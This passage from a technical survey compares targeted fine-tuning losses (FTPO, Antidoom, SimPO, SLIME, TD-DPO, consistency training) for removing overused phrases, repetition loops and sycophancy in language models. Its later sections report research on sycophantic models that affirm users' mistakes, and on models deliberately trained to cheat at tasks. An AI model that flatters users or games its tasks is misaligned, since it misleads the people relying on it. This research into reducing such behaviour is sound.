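The first term penalises any change in a non-target logit. The second penalises each target logit only for movement beyond $\tau$. Paech et al. and the Jais team both set $\lambda_N$ to 0.4, $\lambda_T$ to 0.05 and $\tau$ to 0.5. The full loss is the sum of the preference term and the two anchors.

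Suppose the margin is 2, the rejected token has a logit of 5 and the two chosen tokens have logits of 4 and 6.

| Chosen logit | Lead $\Delta_c$ | Weight $w_c$ | $\log(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c})$ | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.66 |

The mean of the two weighted terms is 1.85. Most of it comes from the token that is still behind.

The original formula in *Antislop* divides by the sum of the weights, here 1.5, instead of the number of chosen tokens, and gives 2.47. The two formulas differ more as tokens approach the margin. If there is only one chosen token, its weight cancels out of the original formula, so the loss falls to 0.69 just before the margin and then drops abruptly to zero, whereas the loss in the Jais version decreases smoothly to zero.

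Both anchors are zero at first because the model is identical to its reference. Suppose training then lowers the rejected logit to 3 and raises the chosen ones to 4.4 and 6.2. The preference term falls to 0.16 in the Jais version. The rejected logit has moved by 2, which is 1.5 more than it can move without penalty, so the target anchor adds about 0.04. If all the other logits in the vocabulary had each moved by just 0.3, the non-target anchor would add about the same amount.

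The non-target anchor averages over the whole vocabulary, so it protects only weakly against a change in a single token. With the 250,624-token vocabulary that most Jais 3 models use, a rise of 10 in one unrelated logit would increase the anchor by only 0.00016. Developers worried about one token becoming dominant, as "textt" did in the Llama-2 experiments of Li and colleagues, need to check for it separately.

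### Why the anchors use logits

A KL penalty, the more familiar anchor, compares probabilities, each of which depends on every logit at that position. In the earlier example, lowering the logit of "Wait" made "So" more likely. An anchor on logits doesn't penalize this increase, because the logit of "So" hasn't changed.

A KL penalty would act on this change in probabilities. If the divergence is measured from the reference model to the current one, its gradient for each logit is the token's new probability minus its old one. The gradient is +0.33 for "So", +0.12 for "Therefore" and −0.45 for "Wait". Training would therefore push down the logits of two tokens unrelated to the fault and push "Wait" back up. Paech and colleagues chose squared differences between logits to avoid this pressure on unrelated tokens.

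Anchoring the logits has a small drawback, which is that the anchors penalise adding the same number to every logit, even though this leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Paech and colleagues also don't report a run with a KL penalty in place of the logit anchors, so the argument for anchoring logits is based on the mathematics rather than on a direct comparison.

They tested the margin and the target anchor on Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each run could train until the model preferred the chosen tokens 95% of the time. A judge model scored the writing out of 100.

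| Setting | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 |
| Default FTPO | 84.5% | 67.9 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 98.2% | 19.6 |
| No anchor on target tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 |
| Target anchor eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 |

With a margin of 16, the preference term rarely switched off, and the model repeated single words. Removing the target anchor did less damage but still ruined the writing. The eightfold anchor protected the writing but left almost half the banned phrases in place. FTPO therefore depends heavily on its safeguards, and a developer who changes them has to test the generated text again.

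### How well FTPO removes overused phrases

Paech and colleagues published *Antislop* in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They find overused phrases by dividing each phrase's frequency in a model's writing by its frequency in human writing. In 2,000 stories and other pieces by Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often as in human text. They compile the most overused words and phrases into a banlist, generate examples with the backtracking sampler and train the model on those examples.

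The main experiment trained Gemma-3-12B with FTPO and with DPO on the same examples, although DPO used only one chosen token per example. The banlists contained about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is relative to the original model's.

| Method and banlist | Phrases removed | Writing quality | MMLU | GSM8K | Diversity |
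|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 59.0% | 88.8% | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 55.9% | 87.6% | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 56.5% | 88.0% | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 59.2% | 88.9% | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 54.9% | 86.1% | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 57.1% | 86.4% | 74 |

FTPO removed 83–92% of the banned phrases and lowered writing quality by at most 1%. DPO removed 81–82%, and its loss of quality grew with the banlist. Paech and colleagues put this loss at 6–15 points, although the scores in their results table give 4.8 to 13.2. The gap was wider in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where the original model scored 51.3, the FTPO models 47.5 to 52.3, and the DPO models 26.9 to 36.6.

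FTPO had side effects. The MMLU score fell by 3.1 points with the shortest banlist but was slightly higher than the original with the longest. A longer banlist should disturb the model more, so this pattern is hard to explain as a direct result of suppressing phrases.

The method also worked less well on the largest of the three models. With a 1,000-item banlist, it removed 89% of the overused phrases from Mistral-Small-3.2 and slightly raised the model's writing score. Llama-3.3-70B became repetitive during training, so Paech and colleagues restricted the changes to its output layer, and the method removed only 66% of the phrases. Language models assigned all the quality scores, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the measurements.

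### Whether the comparison with DPO was fair

The main DPO runs used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and could train until the model preferred the chosen token in 85% of examples. Both settings put DPO at a disadvantage. In a separate experiment, Paech and colleagues found that DPO began to damage the writing once this rate passed 40%, while FTPO could reach nearly 100% with little damage.

They also tested DPO with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 on a banlist of 1,000 patterns. At 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, about as little as with FTPO, but DPO removed only 74.7% of the banned phrases, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. A better choice of $\beta$ would therefore have prevented most of the damage DPO caused in the main comparison, but FTPO would still have removed more phrases.

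The formulas may explain why no single $\beta$ worked well. When two responses differ only in their last token, the quantity inside the DPO loss is $\beta$ times the change in the logit gap since training began. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a pair keeps more than 5% of its full weight until the gap has changed by about 29. The FTPO preference term stops once the preferred token's logit leads by 2, so DPO can push the logits much further than necessary.

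At a $\beta$ of 1.0, the DPO pair falls to 5% of its weight after a change of 2.9. A chosen token that started 5 points behind would still be 2.1 points behind, and the model would still be about eight times as likely to write the rejected token. FTPO measures the current lead instead of the change, so it keeps pushing until the chosen token is ahead.

Paech and colleagues test DPO on single-token pairs but don't report results for DPO with an added anchor, such as the SFT term that helped in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. A developer who already uses DPO could reasonably try adding an anchor first, while also raising $\beta$ and stopping training earlier.

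### What causes a doom loop

Doom loops are a harder case because a sentence can be appropriate the first time a model writes it, and the loop begins only when the model starts to copy it. Liquid AI attributes doom loops to three causes that act together.

The first is a set of tokens that the model falls back on when it is uncertain. Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Alternatively" before they check a step or try another approach. If the model doesn't produce a new approach, the same word can restart the same line of reasoning. Liquid AI counted the tokens that began 20,000 loops in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model. The most common were " the" (11.4%), " So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and " But" (2.5%), which together began only about a quarter of the loops. Because " the" is one of the most common words in English, its top position is weak evidence of overtraining,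 but "Alternatively" is far rarer in ordinary writing.

The second cause is the text already written. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, until the model is almost certain to continue. In one loop that Lazaridis and colleagues examined, a Gemma 4 model gave a probability of 99.997% to the next token, the beginning of "Scorpius".

Low temperature is the third cause of loops, since it reduces the randomness that might break the cycle. *Jais 3* reports that after SFT, its 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and in 7.7% at 0.6.

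### Antidoom: applying FTPO to loops

In July 2026, Liquid AI released Antidoom, a version of FTPO for doom loops. Samuel Paech, the first author of *Antislop*, also wrote the Antidoom announcement, so the two sets of results don't come from independent groups.

Antidoom generates responses at low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops. Its detector flags a response if a piece of text repeats at least four times in a row and the repetitions cover at least 60 characters. The rejected token is the first token of the first repeat. If a model writes "Wait, let me check" and then starts repeating it, only the second "Wait" is rejected, because the first may have been useful.

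The chosen tokens are up to 20 plausible alternatives at the same position. Before training, the program reduces the share of very common rejected tokens. According to Liquid AI, a few words such as "Wait" and "So" would otherwise dominate the data, and suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse.

Generating 20,000 examples for LFM2.5-2.6B took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took another one to two hours on one GPU. The loop rate on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% when the model always picked the most likely token.

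Benchmark scores rose in both models. Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to fewer loops, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. The effect of temperature fits this explanation. Before training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less, but after training both models did best at low temperatures. Part of the apparent benefit of random sampling for reasoning models may therefore come from avoiding loops.

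Liquid AI usually stops training when about 35% of the chosen tokens have become more probable than the rejected one, and reports that longer training often damaged the model and created new loops. Stopping this early may be enough because only one alternative has to become more probable than the rejected token for the model to leave the loop.

Even when training stops at the right time, the model can still loop, because after avoiding one starting token it may get stuck at a different point. Liquid AI recommends collecting new loops from the trained model and repeating the process.

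### Loop rates in six Jais 3 models

The largest published test of FTPO against loops is in *Jais 3*, whose six models range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The developers used Antidoom's detector and public prompt collection, but each model generated its own training examples after SFT. They sampled at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.4, where loops are most common. An alternative counted as a chosen token if it was at least 1% as probable as the best remaining candidate.

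The developers sampled 12,000 of the mined examples for each model, giving less weight to those with the most common loop starters. A rejected token that appeared 100 times as often as the median token received about a quarter of the sampling weight. Further filtering left between 10,530 and 11,486 examples per model.

Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a frozen model. All six models used the same loss settings and stopped when 35% of the chosen tokens were ahead. The developers then tested every stage on 3,061 new prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gave 9,183 responses per model and stage. The table shows the percentage of responses with a loop.

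| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After FTPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5 | 31.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3.7B | 9.1 | 15.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7B | 10.3 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 32B | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 5.5 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 375B (mixture of experts) | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 8.2 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

SFT made all six models loop more often. FTPO then reduced loops in every model, by a factor of 26 in the smallest and about 3 in the largest. The samples are large enough to rule out chance, and FTPO was the only stage between the two measurements. After FTPO, the 7B model also scored about two points higher on average on the Arabic benchmarks.

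The further drop after RLVR is harder to interpret. Every RLVR run started from a model already trained with FTPO, so the results don't show how many loops RLVR would have removed by itself. It might have removed many, since part of its reward penalised repetition and unfinished responses. In LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, which Liquid AI trained with DPO instead of FTPO, RLVR with a repetition penalty removed most of the remaining loops. The *Jais 3* results do show that RLVR didn't undo the effect of FTPO.

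The tests deliberately used temperatures that make loops more likely. The developers recommend 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English, so most users would probably have seen fewer loops than the table shows, even without FTPO.

The loop rates also depend on the detector, which was the same for training and testing. When Lazaridis and colleagues compared Antidoom's detector with human judgements of 81 outputs, it caught 26 of the 44 that people considered repetitive. It missed 12 lists whose entries repeated the same answer and 6 outputs that repeated long blocks of text. The sample was made up of factual lists from Gemma models and deliberately included difficult cases, so the detector may miss fewer loops in Jais 3, but the rates in the table probably still leave out some repetition.

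### FTPO compared with editing a few weights

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops without training. For a response that looped, they estimated how much each neuron (a single unit in the network) contributed to the probability of the repeated token. They then switched off, strengthened or reversed the effect of a few neurons and tested the edited model on complete responses.

One edit reversed a single neuron in the smallest Gemma 4 model and reduced loops from 13 to none on the 128 responses used to choose it. On 96 new responses, loops fell only from 6 to 4, and three of those four had not occurred before the edit. Larger or different edits worked better. Across four Gemma 4 models, the selected edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new responses.

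The researchers compared this approach with FTPO on Qwen3.5-4B. The edit reversed 100 neurons in one layer. For FTPO, they followed the Antidoom recipe with 20,000 generated examples, of which 10,777 remained after filtering. One FTPO run stopped when 40% of the chosen tokens were ahead of the rejected ones, and another made a full pass through the data. All versions answered the same 400 new prompts, and two detectors counted the loops.

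| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, Antidoom's detector | Loops, the researchers' detector | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 88.2% |
| 100-neuron edit | 104 | 42 | 95.2% |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| FTPO, full pass | 26 | 23 | 15.4% |

The early-stopped run removed every loop that either detector could find. With no loops in 400 responses, the true rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.75%. Seven capability benchmarks showed no substantial loss. This result also matters because it comes from outside Liquid AI. The full run left more loops, including some on prompts that hadn't caused them before, and sharply lowered six of the seven benchmark scores.

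FTPO did not reduce looping in Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller Gemma models. The same process found only 2,080 training examples, and the model looped in 18 of 96 test responses both before and after training. Editing three neurons reduced the number of looping responses to 2.

This failure may be due partly to the small amount of data, but more to the kind of loop. In the earlier tests of this model, 12 of 14 loops were numbered lists that kept giving the same answer. Antidoom's detector often misses such lists because the number changes on every line, so the text never repeats exactly. The training data may therefore have contained few examples of the tested fault. Before training, a developer can run the detector on known examples of the fault to check whether it catches them.

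### Reasoning that circles without repeating itself

A response can stop looping and still never reach an answer. Of the 181 Qwen responses that had looped before FTPO, only 68 ended on their own afterwards. The other 113 hit the 4,000-token limit. The neuron edit removed 111 of the original loops, and 57 of those responses finished. Some of the unfinished ones may have needed more tokens for useful reasoning, while others may have kept revising the same point in different words.

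Lazaridis and colleagues studied this second possibility in the two larger Gemma 4 models, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. In one response, a model generated thousands of tokens about the title of a television episode. It wrote that it must be hallucinating, started over, and again wrote that its answer might be wrong. The table gives the outcomes for 48 responses from each version to prompts that often caused trouble.

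| Model | Detected loop | Unfinished, no exact loop | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Detected loops fell in both models, but fewer responses finished. In most of the responses that no longer looped, the model kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens. A repetition penalty of 1.15 helped the 26B model more than the edit did. Without any edit, the penalty raised the number of finished responses from 14 to 29, although 13 responses still looped.

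These figures are for weight edits, and the researchers did not sort the unfinished FTPO responses the same way. But FTPO has a similar limit, because its training examples need a token where exact repetition begins. There may be no such token when a model keeps rephrasing the same doubt, and even in an ordinary loop the token may come late. Liquid AI cites evidence from *Circular Reasoning* that models get stuck on an idea before they start repeating the words. FTPO could therefore prevent the exact repetition while the model stays stuck on the idea, so a developer has to count finished and correct answers as well as loops.

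## Targeted losses over whole responses

FTPO requires a fault to begin at a specific token, and many faults don't. An answer can be twice as long as it should be without containing a wrong sentence, and the agreement in a flattering reply may be spread over several phrases. For these faults, developers usually keep DPO's comparison of two whole responses and change how the loss counts their tokens.

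### Excess length

DPO is sensitive to length because $h(y)$, the change in a response's log-probability since training began, is a sum over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. Then $h$ is 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, so the gap has grown by 2 and the loss has fallen, even though training changed every token's log-probability equally. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof of this sensitivity and corrects for it by changing how the loss computes likelihoods. With this change, outputs became 10–40% shorter.

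Preference data can add a bias of its own, if judges choose the longer of two answers because it looks more thorough. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) puts a length penalty into the objective behind DPO. The model then maximises $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, minus the usual penalty for drift, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the price of each one. The derivation that led to DPO now gives

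$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

In one example pair, both responses give the same correct answer, and the judge chose the 300-token response over the 100-token one only because it was longer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the length term is $0.01 \times (300 - 100) = 2$. The table shows its effect at $\beta = 0.1$ for this pair and for one with the lengths swapped. The weight scales the pair's gradient.

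| Pair | Starting weight, DPO | Starting weight, with length term | Gap where weight reaches 5%, DPO | Same gap, with length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 0.50 | 0.12 | 29 | 9 |
| Shorter response chosen | 0.50 | 0.88 | 29 | 49 |

The loss still pushes the model towards the padded answer, but only about a quarter as hard. If 88% of judges preferred the longer answer and 12% the shorter one, the two pushes would cancel at the start, and the model wouldn't move. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means guessing how strongly length alone sways the judges. The paper reports better results on evaluations that adjust for length. But the term depends only on token counts, so it also discounts an answer that is longer because it includes a necessary step.

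A second approach divides by length instead of penalising it. Length-normalised DPO replaces each $h(y)$ with its average per token. *SimPO* (2024) also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several such variants, gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

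*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives SimPO's gradient, which scales each token's contribution by $1/|y|$. A token in the 300-token response therefore contributes a third as much as one in the 100-token response, so length no longer gives the longer response more influence. But the judge still preferred the padded answer. If both responses have the same average log-probability, the pair's weight is $\sigma(\gamma)$, slightly more than half, and SimPO trains the model towards the padded answer as readily as towards any other chosen response.

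The SimPO paper tested the loss with one part removed at a time, and removing the length normalisation did the most damage. Without it, the trained model ranked pairs wrongly when the chosen response was the shorter one, and its likelihoods had a much stronger positive correlation with response length.

Later comparisons are less favourable. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) trained three small models with SimPO, and in three of six benchmark comparisons the trained model did worse than the SFT model it started from. The choice of $\beta$ may be partly responsible, since a $\beta$ meant for DPO can change the model far too much when the loss averages over tokens, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. Afanasyev and Iov don't give the value they used for SimPO.

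### Falling likelihood of good responses

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as Razin and colleagues showed. The SimPO loss can too, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the change. In 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a variant of DPO called DPO-Positive to fix failures of preference training. Like SimPO, SLIME (February 2026) uses no reference model, but it adds separate terms for the chosen and the rejected response.

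Let $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses, and let $\Delta = \bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLIME}} = -\lambda_w \bar\ell_w \;+\; \lambda_l\, \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t \in y_l} \log\big(1 + e^{-\ell_t - \delta}\big)^{p} \;+\; \lambda_d \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ in the rejected response, and the power $p$ applies to the whole logarithm.

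The first term is SFT on the chosen response. Its gradient is constant, so the term keeps raising that response's likelihood no matter how well the model already ranks the pair.

The third term pushes the chosen and rejected responses apart until the gap between them, $\Delta$, reaches the hard margin $m_h$, which Afanasyev and Iov set to 1.5. At that point the tokens of the chosen response are on average $e^{1.5}$ (about 4.5) times as likely as those of the rejected one. The soft margin $m_s$ gradually weakens the push before then. With $\lambda_d = 1$, the size of the gradient is about 1.19 at $\Delta = 0$, 0.81 at $\Delta = 1$ and zero from $\Delta = 1.5$ onwards.

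The middle term keeps the tokens of the rejected response from becoming too unlikely. The reasoning is that most of a rejected response is usually good grammar and partly sound argument, which the model shouldn't unlearn. With the published settings ($\lambda_l = 0.1$, $\delta = 1.25$, $p = 2.5$), the penalty is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 50%, 2.1 at 1% and 18 at 0.01%.

This term can both help and hinder the correction of a single fault. When a rejected token has a probability of 1%, the middle term pushes it up with a strength of about 1.5, while the third term pushes it down with a strength of at most about 1.2. The net push is upward for any rejected token with a probability below roughly 1.5%, including the one that makes the response bad. SLIME would therefore work better on a fault that the model commits often than on one that it already commits rarely.

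Afanasyev and Iov compared the losses on UltraFeedback, using a third of the data for SFT and the rest for preference training. Both benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, use a judge model. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10, and Arena-Hard measures how often the tested model's answers beat those of a fixed baseline model.

| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
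| Llama-3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME has the best score in five of six rows, but on Arena-Hard its margin of error overlaps with DPO's for all three models. Its gains on MT-Bench are clearer.

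Removing parts of the loss from the Gemma run suggests where those gains come from. Without the term for the chosen response, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's. Removing any other part lowered it by between 0.25 and 0.41. Differences of that size are hard to interpret, because the score moved up and down between 5.66 and 6.15 as the exponent $p$ was raised from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.5, and each configuration had only one random seed. The evidence therefore supports the plain SFT term on the chosen response much better than the rest of the design, which adds seven settings to tune. Afanasyev and Iov also infer from benchmark scores that good responses are unlearned, and don't report the likelihoods of chosen responses during training.

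### Sycophancy at the tokens that differ

SLIME's middle term treats every token of the rejected response alike. If the developer knows which tokens contain the fault, the loss can concentrate on them. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) did this for Chinese-language models that act as therapists for autistic children. Here, a reply is sycophantic if it affirms a child's factual mistake or drops the therapist's question to follow a change of subject.

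Their method begins with the data. A language model rewrites a sycophantic reply with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen response, or spoils a good reply in the same way to produce the rejected one. After an expert had removed unsuitable pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing. A program then marks the text that both responses share, and the loss replaces $h(y_l)$ with a weighted sum:

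$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[h(y_w) - \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\right]\right)\right]$$

The weight $w_t$ is 2 for tokens that appear only in the rejected response and 0.5 for shared ones. Suppose a child says that excavators have wings. The rejected reply is "Yes. What type of machine is it?" and the chosen reply is the same except that it begins with "No". TD-DPO pushes "Yes" down twice as hard as DPO would, and the shared question half as hard.

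Lai and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, first with SFT on therapy dialogues and then with one of several preference losses. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 judged sycophancy. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the reply. The last two columns show results on ordinary therapy dialogues.

| Training | Replies without sycophancy | Tokens per reply | Repetition | Tokens, ordinary dialogues | Repetition, ordinary dialogues |
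|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.2% | 9.5 | 1.0% | 10.3 | 0.6% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.1% | 19.3 | 4.3% |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 0.4% | 9.1 | 0.3% |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.3% | 10.3 | 0.9% |

TD-DPO produced ten more good replies than DPO out of 182 with one model, and 17 or 18 more with the other two. A human expert's ratings gave similar results. SimPO may have been at a disadvantage because every method used a $\beta$ of 0.08, which is very low for a loss that averages over tokens.

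TD-DPO preserved the model's behavior on ordinary dialogues well, but not completely. Replies stayed the same length, but the human therapists' reference replies became somewhat less likely than they had been after SFT. DPO reduced their likelihood more, and TD-DPO's replies resembled the references only slightly more than DPO's did.

### How DPO made replies run on

DPO reduced sycophancy but almost doubled the length of the replies. In one test, the DPO model corrected a child about an excavator and then asked "What type of machine is it?" over and over.

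Lai and colleagues traced this to the end-of-text token, which a model writes when it has finished. They gave each model a complete reference reply and measured the probability that it would stop there. DPO lowered this probability well below its level after SFT, while TD-DPO left it almost unchanged. Using DPO to correct one fault can therefore cause another, because a model that fails to stop is likely to repeat itself.

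Ordinary DPO may have favoured longer replies because the chosen replies in the training pairs were about 27% longer than the rejected ones. When the researchers let the rewriting model edit freely, the chosen replies became 50% longer than the rejected ones, and DPO's outputs grew from 17.8 to 19.2 tokens. SimPO, which corrects for length, kept replies short when trained on the original pairs.

The weights on shared text are another likely cause. Lai and colleagues also tried weighting only the chosen response, weighting both responses, and ignoring shared text. The table shows the results for each version and how strongly it pushes the probability of shared text up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one.

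| Version | Push up on shared text | Push down on shared text | Replies without sycophancy | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-DPO (rejected response weighted) | 1 | 0.5 | 92.3% | 0.3% |
| Both responses weighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90.1% | 1.4% |
| Shared text ignored | 0 | 0 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 86.8% | 4.1% |
| Chosen response weighted | 0.5 | 1 | 80.8% | 5.3% |

The two versions that push shared text down at full strength produce the most repetition. The chosen and rejected replies both end with the end-of-text token, so it probably counts as shared text. TD-DPO would then push that token up twice as hard as it pushes it down, which in effect adds a mild SFT term on the shared text. A developer using ordinary DPO can check whether training is pushing the end-of-text token down by tracking its probability at the end of a set of good responses.

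How well TD-DPO would work in other settings is uncertain. The replies are very short, and the experiments were run offline, without children using the models. Every test case also contains a wrong or evasive answer from the child, so a model that contradicted every child would get a perfect score. Lai and colleagues partly address this with a general multiple-choice dataset in which the user's suggestion is sometimes right. After training on that dataset, TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy and DPO 70.8%, a difference of about seven questions.

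### Training a model to ignore misleading cues

Sycophancy often depends on one detail in the prompt. A model may answer correctly when asked directly but switch to a wrong answer if the user adds "I think it's B". Consistency training uses the model's own answer to the prompt without this cue as the target for the prompt with it, so nobody has to write a correct response or mark the sycophantic words.

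Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, is SFT with a particular choice of target. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives a loss that, for one prompt with a cue, becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cue}}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

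where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model before training. Activation consistency training (ACT) leaves the response out and makes the network's internal state on the two prompts alike:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ computes at position $t$ (not the log-ratio that $h$ denotes elsewhere). The average covers only the text after the cue, where the two prompts match word for word. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

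Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea behind ACT without training. They copied Gemma 2 2B's internal states from the clean prompt into the model while it read the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied the states of only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

In the comparison with DPO, the chosen response was the answer to the clean prompt and the rejected response was the answer to the prompt with the cue. BCT and DPO therefore had the same targets, but DPO also pushed the model away from its current answer. The average BCT gradient is zero once the model answers the prompt with the cue as it originally answered the clean one, while the DPO gradient continues to widen the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses beyond that point.

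BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally across Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT didn't lower MMLU scores, and raised them slightly for the two largest Gemma models. DPO worked extremely well on the smallest model but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is closer to the models in commercial use, so its result favours BCT over DPO, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend with size.

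Because the targets come from the model, consistency training can only be as good as the model's answers to clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models they had deliberately made faulty. In the sycophantic models, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. In models trained to cheat at tasks, ACT reduced cheating by 55 points and BCT reduced it by 49.

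Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting model. The earlier experiments used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound, whereas an already sycophantic model's answers to such prompts often contain the fault. Africa and Mani's example doesn't fit this explanation very well, since its clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no claim to agree with. Whether or not the explanation is right, it's easy to count how many target answers contain the fault before training on them.

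Consistency training also has a drawback when the starting model is sound. Users are sometimes right, and a model that ignores every suggestion will ignore the good ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two other versions, one that matches attention patterns and one that uses reinforcement learning to match answer rates. They measured how often a wrong suggestion made a correct answer wrong and how often a correct suggestion fixed a wrong answer.

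Training reduced both the harmful effect of wrong suggestions and the useful effect of correct ones. The useful effect fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the harmful one, except with BCT on Llama, which barely reduced the harmful effect. The loss makes this likely, because a model can minimise the loss by ignoring the cue, whether the cue is right or wrong. For Gemma, 239 of the 1,213 training questions contained a correct suggestion, and the target answer disagreed with the suggestion in 144 of those 239.

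The correction also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention version removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect, and BCT made Llama slightly more sycophantic. Training with cues in several positions made BCT work on cues at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the front.

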